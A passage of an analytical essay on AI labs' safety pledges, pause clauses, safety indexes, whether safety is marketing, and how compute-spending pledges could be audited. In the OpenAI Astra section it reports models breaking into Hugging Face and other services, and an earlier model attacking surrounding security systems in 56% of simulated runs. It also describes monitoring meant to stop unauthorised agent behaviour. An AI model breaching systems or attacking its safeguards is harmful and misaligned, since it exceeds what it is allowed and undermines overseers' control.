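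None of the indicators measures spending. The closest is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned it. OpenAI, the top scorer overall, hadn't published enough evidence to earn the point, though its teams may have had enough money.

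Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The study also includes promises that companies kept but that probably changed little. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company selling a model will describe the model's abilities whether or not it has promised the White House to do so.

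The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices fitted the commitments better. Two months is a small difference, so the gap is weak evidence that commitments work better the longer a company has had them. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report after making a pledge, partly to clarify whether it changed what they did.

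### The July 2026 index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents available up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

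| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

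The last column is the most relevant to safety research because it covers a company's technical safety research and support for outside researchers, along with its strategy and internal monitoring. No company scored higher than D+. But like the White House study, the index doesn't report how much each company spent.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts.

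Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could easily have affected the grades. The experts judged companies against an absolute standard, so reviewers less worried about human extinction might have given Anthropic's existential safety work a B. The reviewers' views matter much less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

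Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, such as the one on protecting safeguards from later modification. But Mistral's low grade also reflects problems that have little to do with open weights, such as not having published a full safety framework.

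Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and noted that more than half of them had now answered the survey. Companies had shown almost no interest in the early editions, though answering a survey is one of the easiest ways for a company to look responsible.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said what it would do if a model in training became capable enough to need the company's Level 3 security before that security was ready: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote made an exception to this promise, keeping open the option of lowering the required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

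On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter precautions that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every lab does. If a careful lab stopped and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

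In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also said that the US government had been slow to regulate, and that the strictest requirements might be impossible for any single company to meet. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

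The same post contains some of the best evidence that a commitment can change conduct. Anthropic wrote that it developed more accurate filters against chemical and biological weapons to meet its own Level 3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its own policy worked, but the claim about filters is specific and plausible, because a team that can't launch a model without a filter has a strong reason to finish it.

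The policy has also sometimes included figures for safety resources. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic expected Level 3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. At the company's later size of about 5,000, that would be 250 to 500 people. The first version specified 1% of compute for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort an attacker would make. The new requirement is more sensible if 1% was arbitrary, but harder for an outsider to check.

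Around the same time, the company reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses on its policy page, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic testing techniques. It judged that none had posed much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The lapses were minor and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but the episode shows that a company that writes its own rules can loosen one after breaking it.

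Anthropic said it had met Level 3 at a reasonable cost. It then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that might have been very expensive to meet. It could have kept the old wording and defined those levels so weakly that it was sure to pass, and it deserves some credit for openly rejecting that option. But the rewrite means the promise to pause was never tested at those levels, where it would have been hardest to keep.

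Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* wondered whether the company would still pause development at all. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit. In the July version, the company says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its specific commitments don't cover. It could meet that commitment by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against it.

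Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals in place of some firm requirements, and grades its own progress. It met two of the goals within six weeks. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

Changing a definition can also change what a commitment requires. In July Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A model now doesn't cross it if overall progress stays steady or slows down, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend will probably continue. That autumn the company warned investors that it might "imminently" cross the threshold, so the revision evidently hadn't put it out of reach.

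Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Dario Amodei, who defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic's costly safety decisions over the previous year far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. He cited strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, support for California's AI safety law and the dispute with the Pentagon.

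Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei's reply also misses part of the criticism. Past sacrifices are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders are willing to do, but a binding promise would matter most if those leaders changed their minds or were replaced.

The policy's biggest effect may have been outside the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind became a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If so, Anthropic's voluntary commitment helped create legal duties that also apply to its rivals and that Anthropic can't remove by publishing a new version of its policy.

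### What labs may do if a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written competitors into their frameworks. The clauses differ in how much they demand of the lab:

| Lab and version | When the clause applies | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements, but must announce this, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer |
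| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | The company's own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on theirs |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic will delay development as needed, either to show that it has contained catastrophic risk or to match those competitors |

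OpenAI's clause is clearer than Google DeepMind's because it sets conditions and requires a public announcement. However, its requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than a rival is a low bar when the rival is careless. Anthropic's clause, by contrast, specifies when the company will slow down. But it does not require a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about.

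All three labs judge for themselves whether their conditions apply. Each will probably see more of its own precautions than of its rivals', because it knows about all of its own work and only some of theirs. Several labs could therefore lower their standards in response to one another, even if none wanted to go first.

There is a good argument for such clauses. An unconditional promise to stop isn't worth much if nobody expects the lab to keep it, and a pause by one lab might achieve very little. But the clauses make the promises a much weaker restraint during a race, when safety measures are most likely to conflict with speed.

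The Future of Life Institute saw the same problem in the labs' calls for an industry-wide pause. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option in principle, but no lab had committed to pause first. Both companies supported a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that all of them could verify.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

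Within weeks, OpenAI had stopped some of its training without waiting for anyone. Its models had broken into Hugging Face that July, and Fortune (2026) reported that the break-in had also reached four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

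Some later reports don't match OpenAI's account. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, wrote that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run after "cybersecurity researchers" rated Astra critical, and that some business customers lost access mid-task without warning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that after the Hugging Face incident the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold for longer. It attributed the slowdown to both the incident and early evidence about Astra, which it assessed against its own framework. It did not confirm the critical rating until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

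Neither post mentions customers suddenly losing access. OpenAI did warn in September that, once Astra was available, a new monitor might stop customers' tasks if it detected unauthorised behaviour. Voss may have confused that warning with the training pause.

OpenAI let the large run go ahead on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments. It did not say when the hold on the large run began, but if it began straight after the July incident, it lasted at most about eight weeks. It is also unclear whether the run was already under way when the hold began, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it.

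The company wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. It estimated that the new monitoring uses compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored (compute used to run models rather than train them), so the monitoring must take up a smaller share of the company's total compute.

OpenAI also reported that in a simulated hacking test with safeguards off, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributed Astra's behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so we can't credit all of the improvement to work done during the pause.

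The safety framework probably contributed to the slowdown on Astra. OpenAI had set the threshold before it knew which model would reach it, and it acted while the evidence was still preliminary. The case that the framework contributed to the two-week pause is weaker, because OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its own models. Almost any company would have wanted to secure its systems after that, whatever it had promised.

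Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, nevertheless called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. The article cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted. It also listed four people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems.

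By early September, Anthropic had also paused some training. According to Fortune (2026), the two companies now seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a rival. Both were preparing to go public, so a short pause helped them in a way that a long one would not have.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that smaller-scale research would continue.

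The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that if one company waited six weeks to begin one stage of training, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. The two figures can both be right because they measure different things, the wait at one company and the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous AI.

Much of a lab's progress doesn't depend on when a particular training run starts. If final training runs take about a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, most of its research can continue during the delay. The chips reserved for pretraining can run other experiments in the meantime. The run that begins in January can use what researchers learn from them, so the model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

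A delay at Anthropic doesn't stop other labs from working. If one of them is going to reach a dangerous capability first, the delay may not change when that happens.

A six-week delay at Anthropic can postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. To use hypothetical numbers, if research continues during the delay and Anthropic loses only a fifth of the progress it would have made, the company is set back a little over eight days. If the arrival of dangerous AI depends one-third on Anthropic's progress and two-thirds on everyone else's, it is postponed by less than three days.

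The median also leaves out the extremes. The delay could postpone dangerous AI by much more than three days if Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals, but it might not postpone it at all if Anthropic is behind.

A lab can give up a substantial amount of money through a delay that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. If having the next model on sale would increase revenue by 5% (another invented number), six weeks without it would cost the company roughly $390 million.

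The two or three days also measure only part of the benefit. Anthropic wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and a safer model would be worth having even if it arrived on the same day. The benefit depends heavily on who gets the chips in the meantime. If safety researchers use them, the delay is in effect a temporary increase in safety spending, but if capabilities researchers do, Anthropic could enter January with better methods for making models more powerful and little more knowledge of how to control them.

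The delay might also have a larger effect if rivals copied it, because they would no longer be catching up while Anthropic waited. Anthropic hopes to encourage such copying through its "race to the top" strategy.

Anthropic's written policy does not appear to have required the delay. The company had removed its firmest promise to pause nine months earlier, and for most situations it now said only that it would strongly consider pausing. Its leaders may have acted out of conviction, to encourage governments and other labs to slow down too, or because hundreds of employees had called for the means to slow down. If the old promise had still been in force, many people would have credited it with the delay, quite possibly by mistake.

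## Is safety a form of marketing?

A reputation for safety can help an AI lab sell products, hire researchers and win over politicians, so safety is at least partly marketing. That doesn't make the concern behind it fake. People who call AI safety marketing usually have one of four complaints in mind:

- Labs exaggerate how much they spend on safety.
- They relabel ordinary product work as safety work.
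- They warn of danger to make their products seem powerful.
- They seek rules that would burden their rivals.

Each complaint needs different evidence, and a lab could be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

### Exaggerated spending

The most convincing complaints that AI labs exaggerate their safety spending come from people close to OpenAI's Superalignment team. They said the team received only a small part of the compute OpenAI had promised.

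The accusation that safety is a form of marketing holds only if a lab named an amount, delivered less, and let people keep believing the original figure. The case against OpenAI is fairly strong but unproven. It named an amount and probably gave the intended team much less, though nobody outside the company knows what other teams received. In 2024, Sam Altman restated the pledge in words that made it sound larger.

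The accusation that safety is marketing doesn't fit Anthropic well. In its one published estimate, the company left out research that also improves its products, which made its safety share look smaller. It has usually described its efforts without giving a figure. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company's public-benefit disclosures describe "effort rather than results". Claims about effort are very hard to disprove, so a lab that avoids numbers is also protected from this accusation.

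### Product work with a safety label

By 2023, researchers worried about extreme risks were complaining that capabilities work was being relabelled as safety work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns against "misrepresenting capabilities developments as safety improvements". In its example, a method makes a model better at reasoning. Because people prefer correct reasoning, a company could advertise that the method makes the model adhere more closely to human values, although it mainly makes the model more capable.

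The argument that safety is marketing makes three claims. The work improves the product, it adds little safety beyond what any better product would have, and the lab calls it safety anyway. The second claim is the hardest to establish. Ren and colleagues did so for some popular alignment tests by showing that scores largely tracked general capability. They also described the sceptics' view that alignment has become "business alignment", in which labs fit models to customers' preferences about tasks such as completing code and editing copy.

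Defenders of alignment research reply that a model's capability is different from what some call its "aimability", or how well people can direct it. A highly capable model that ignores its instructions would be badly aligned. Ren and colleagues don't trust such verbal distinctions and want measurements instead. A simpler test is whether a lab with no interest in safety would have paid for the same work. Such a lab would certainly pay for training on human feedback today, because customers want assistants that follow instructions, but it would have had much less reason to pay for interpretability research in 2024.

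Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different complaint in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while focusing on possible catastrophes and neglecting present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. But researchers worried about extreme risks might well consider fixing those errors product work rather than safety work. If Anthropic moved money from research on future systems to everyday reliability, it would address Khlaaf's complaint but give those researchers reason to object.

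### Danger as advertising

Altman made the best-known version of this accusation after Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing the company to someone who announces "We have built a bomb" and then offers to sell "a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman also conceded there would be "legitimate safety concerns".

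The accusation that safety is marketing is true only if warnings make a product look powerful, people pay more because of that, and the lab either exaggerates the danger or talks about it mainly for the money. The first condition is plausible. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI might soon design its own successors. Anthropic wrote that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May and that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Fudan University notes that investors could read the same figures as proof of technical leadership.

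The charge of exaggeration is weaker. The critic Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because its main evidence concerned programming tools supervised by humans, not AI improving itself. Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta, which built its AI reputation on openly released models, argued that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world needed for human-level AI. But Claude was taking over more of Anthropic's research that year, so the gap between supervised tools and self-improving AI was closing fast. Government agencies wanted Mythos even while the Pentagon was blacklisting Anthropic, its maker. OpenAI later slowed work on its own Astra because the model had similar hacking abilities.

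Some evidence also suggests that presenting a model as dangerous is a poor way to sell it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, then argued that the ability that worried the government was widely available elsewhere, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company using danger to market its models would probably not say that a rival's model had the same ability, although Anthropic also had an obvious interest in getting the order lifted.

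Investors also seem an unlikely audience. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked that ending civilisation was "a doozy of a risk factor". Mowshowitz found Anthropic "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus, whereas the company would have emphasised the danger if it had thought that would sell shares.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the broader claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Showing that it does would require evidence that the talk caused the investment and didn't merely coincide with it. Investors had another good reason to invest because the products were improving quickly and customers were paying for them.

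Marcus has made a similar accusation against Altman. OpenAI released a policy paper on superintelligence on the day the *New Yorker* published its investigation. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus writes that when Altman is in trouble "he often tries to change the narrative with hype". The timing is consistent with that accusation, but Marcus presents the motive only as a suspicion.

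### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve a particular group, often the industry it is supposed to control, at the public's expense. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

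Legal scholars make a more general version of the argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that technology companies can help write rules that "convert public fears into private moats". It argues that AI is especially vulnerable to this because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

The argument requires that a lab asks for rules, that the rules hurt its rivals more than itself, and that the public gets too little in return. Anthropic does ask for rules. Whether they hurt its rivals more depends on how they are written. If complying with a law cost every developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.02% of its annualised revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half. If the law applied only to very large developers, the start-up would spend nothing on compliance.

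Open-model developers have a stronger objection. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor everyone who uses the model or withdraw the copies, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. A rule requiring companies to do either would effectively ban open models. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, has complained that even a voluntary safety index penalises companies for publishing weights. Stokel-Walker notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) that the big US labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open models cut into their business.

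A rule can hurt a lab's rivals and still benefit the public, as hygiene laws do even though large restaurant chains can follow them more easily. The dispute is then over how much the public benefits. Someone who thinks open models could help to cause a catastrophe may consider restrictions worth the loss of competition. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic", and on that view the same restrictions would reduce competition and bring little benefit.

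Anthropic rejects the accusation. Clark called it "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks isn't a neutral judge either, since he is a venture capitalist as well as an official.

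Showing capture doesn't require proving bad faith, since the process "need not be a corrupt one", according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An honest lab might recommend the precautions it knows best, which are usually its own, and end up with a law that suits it. The paper also observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. Capture may therefore show up years later, in how labs use a law rather than in what they asked for.

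In September 2026 Sacks made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down, but should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). An agreement among the leaders to slow down could protect their lead, whatever its purpose. But OpenAI had already paused some training that August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November without any exemption. The delays were short, but they count against the idea that the labs talked about slowing down only to get something from the government.

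### The race to the top

Anthropic's main defence of mixing safety with business is its "race to the top" strategy. A successful lab shows that it can take precautions and still make a profit. Customers, recruits and governments then start to expect the same precautions from other labs, which copy them to stay competitive. The strategy relies partly on marketing, because rivals are unlikely to copy a precaution that nobody notices.

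Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considers how technological leaders might set norms for their competitors by signaling beneficence. Compliance with the norm has to be hard to fake, or rivals will announce the same precautions without taking them. The norm also has to survive competition, and Rosenstock notes that expensive signals "might be incompatible with competitive success". The precautions that spread most easily will therefore probably be those that require little money or effort.

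The record fits the worry that safety is a form of marketing. Rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework, which was a success for its strategy, but the leading labs have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause, the hardest part to keep.

Even if the race to the top succeeds, it pressures other labs to move faster, because Anthropic must keep building frontier models to have any influence. The strategy is worthwhile only if the precautions that rivals copy do more good than the extra competition does harm, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to know.

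The strategy shows why commercial benefit is poor evidence of insincerity. A cook who keeps a clean kitchen to avoid poisoning people will also get good reviews, and we wouldn't conclude from the reviews that the cook doesn't care. Governments may be able to act without settling the question of motive. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the British politician Darren Jones, who described a debate ranging from fears about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in."

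### How costly signals work

Anyone who wants to judge a lab's motives needs to look for behaviour that an insincere lab wouldn't copy. Economists call such behaviour a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain how employers judge workers whose ability they can't see. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies it to companies' environmental claims. Any company can publish a climate pledge, but it can't "decommission a coal boiler through its communications team".

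Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to any lab, and a pledge costs a committed lab $6 million and an uncommitted lab $14 million. The committed lab gains $4 million by making the pledge, while the uncommitted lab would lose $4 million and so doesn't make it. Outsiders can then tell the two apart. If the pledge cost each lab only $1 million, both would gain $9 million by making it, and outsiders couldn't tell from the pledge which lab was committed.

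The same pledge can be a smaller sacrifice for the committed lab than for the uncommitted one, because the committed lab values the resulting safety research. Suppose the pledge diverts chips worth 14 from other projects at each lab. If the committed lab values the research at 8, its net loss is 6. The uncommitted lab doesn't value the research, so it loses the full 14.

| Value of the reputation | Cost to committed lab | Cost to uncommitted lab | Who makes the pledge? |
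|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 14 | Only the committed lab |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Both |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | Both |

The third row shows that expense alone doesn't make a pledge credible. A pledge that costs 6 is a substantial sacrifice, but it isn't evidence of commitment if an uncommitted lab could make it at the same cost. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) formally states the general condition that imitation must cost an insincere sender at least as much as the sender gains from it. The pledge in the first row is therefore larger than necessary. It would still work if both labs' costs shrank in proportion, down to 10 for the uncommitted lab and about 4.3 for the committed one.

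The paper also shows how AI assistance can make imitation easy enough for both kinds of sender to behave alike. This matters for safety documents. Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. A long, polished report used to take a lot of staff time, but AI can now do much of the writing, so length and polish are weaker evidence than they were.

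In the last row, the pledge stops working because the reputation has become more valuable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of AI, calls this a power shift. A lab preparing to sell shares may face something similar, since a good reputation is worth more to it that year. *Demonstrating Restraint* also describes a type shift, in which the sender's aims change after it has sent an honest signal. A lab's leaders could make a sincere pledge and, three years later, care less about it or have left.

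### Four signals from the labs

A vague percentage pledge is weak evidence of a lab's commitment to safety, because any lab can make one with little risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as those that harm the sender if it backs down. OpenAI worded its 20% pledge so loosely that it was hard for anyone to show that the company had backed down. The pledge did eventually damage OpenAI's reputation, but only because insiders talked.

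Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits from its military contract is a much better signal. Dario Amodei refused under threat of a blacklisting that could have cost billions of dollars, by the company's estimate, and before anyone knew that the dispute would win Claude new users. An uncommitted lab would probably have dropped the limits. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cared about them, but little evidence of how much it spends on safety research.

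Fudan University argues that even Anthropic's limits mainly protect Americans. That is true of the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but the limit on autonomous weapons would presumably protect mostly people abroad. The university argues more convincingly that Anthropic's restraint is selective, citing a *Financial Times* report that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

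Delaying a model falls in between. CSET's brief, which Helen Toner co-wrote while on OpenAI's board, treated Anthropic's early decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similar product as a costly signal. Anthropic may have lost an early lead with consumers by waiting. It probably gave up less by withholding Mythos, because it was already short of chips, so a lab without a commitment to safety might have done the same. The six-week training delay in November is more persuasive, since Anthropic announced it after its share offering, when a better reputation could no longer raise the price.

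The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are the weakest of the four signals, however alarming they sound. Securities law encourages such disclosures, so a lab with no commitment to safety would include much the same warnings. Chakravorti adds that the filing presents the harms "as they might become a cost to Anthropic", rather than as costs to everyone else.

Warnings outside the prospectus can carry greater legal risk than those in it. The State of AI, a news site, argues that existential risk was for years "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", but the company now tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Amodei's blunt public estimates of the danger may therefore be better evidence of sincerity than the filing's careful wording, though they also attract attention.

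### What would point to marketing?

If safety were only marketing, executives should sound more relaxed about danger in private than in public. The evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. Amodei was already warning staff bluntly in 2022, well before cheap Chinese models threatened the company's business. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Altman's public statement that fear of AI "is justified", but doubts about his candour make it harder to rely on.

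Safety announcements often come at suspicious times, which also favours the marketing account, but timing is weaker evidence when a lab has frequent commercial events. OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship hours after the *New Yorker* article. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown three days after filing confidentially for its listing, but it had also raised $65 billion the week before the filing, and it released new models five days after the call. If a company has a major commercial event every ten days, a report published on a random day has about a 30% chance of appearing within three days after one.

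Fudan University also finds it telling that Amodei didn't sign the 2023 open letter asking labs for a six-month pause in training models more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4. Self-interest doesn't explain this well, because Anthropic was much smaller then, and a smaller rival could have used the six months to catch up.

The marketing account is more convincing for promises that become expensive to keep. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that a binding commitment "alive at $183 billion was gone by $380 billion" in company valuation. The article also acknowledges that "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you". Anthropic's leaders may never have meant the promise, or they may have sincerely come to believe that pausing alone would do no good. In either case, people who had relied on the promise lost it when it began to matter.

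Sacrifices that bring a lab no publicity would be evidence of sincerity. These are naturally hard to find, but Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands for months before the dispute became public. It also proposed giving the government power to block model releases, including Anthropic's own. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would prefer a rule it was sure it could meet, though Anthropic may expect to do well in government reviews.

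Some of the most useful evidence would come from tracking safety's share of research compute as a lab's revenue grows and its chips become scarcer. A lab that used safety mainly as advertising would have little reason to protect that share if nobody could see it. Anthropic has published data for only one week, which is not enough to show a trend.

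## How could a safety-spending pledge be checked?

A lab could make a safety-spending pledge checkable by saying exactly what it will measure and letting an outside auditor compare the result with records of how the lab used its chips. No frontier lab appears to have made such a pledge. In November 2026, two researchers published a fairly detailed plan for the records and audits, and in December a California senator introduced a bill that would make the largest labs publish some of the same information.

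### What the pledge has to fix

OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% gave a percentage and a four-year period but left most other details open. A checkable pledge also has to fix the unit, the total that the percentage refers to, what counts as safety, who verifies the result and what happens if the lab falls short. It needs a minimum for each part of the period too, or the lab can put everything off until the end. OpenAI could have written something like this:

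| Detail | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Unit | Hours of chip use, converted to equivalents of one standard chip |
| Total | All the chips OpenAI had in use or on order on 5 July 2023, published as a number |
| Period | At least a fifth of that capacity in every quarter until July 2027 |
| Safety | Research on aligning superintelligence, leaving out product filters and any work that also makes models more capable |
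| Verifier | An outside auditor who can see all the compute records and publishes a result each quarter |
| Breach | OpenAI makes up the shortfall in the next quarter and starts no new large training run until it has |

Chip-hours are a better unit than dollars, because a lab that paid double for short-term capacity could report twice the safety spending and do no more research. A quarterly minimum probably matters most. With one in place, an auditor could have reported on three full quarters before OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, so nobody would have had to rely on anonymous sources.

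This version is stricter than OpenAI's original promise in one way, since OpenAI could have met that promise partly with alignment work that also improved its products. Classifying such work by its main purpose would be closer to the original, but an auditor would have to judge what the researchers intended.

The penalty for missing the pledge has to cost the lab more than it saves by missing it. If research takes 60% of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, each percentage point of research compute costs about $59 million a quarter. A $1 million fine would hardly matter. Holding back a training run would be a much stronger penalty, but someone other than the lab's leaders has to be able to enforce it.

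### Logging every chip

Dean and Larsen's proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it mainly tracks the compute used to make models more capable. The same records would show roughly how much compute goes to safety. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

The lab starts by keeping a database of everything its chips do. Each entry records the kind of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the lab also records the code, the data and links to any AI agents that the job started or that started it. For customers' requests, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the lab later trained on the results. It also keeps transcripts, unless the customer has an agreement that their data won't be stored.

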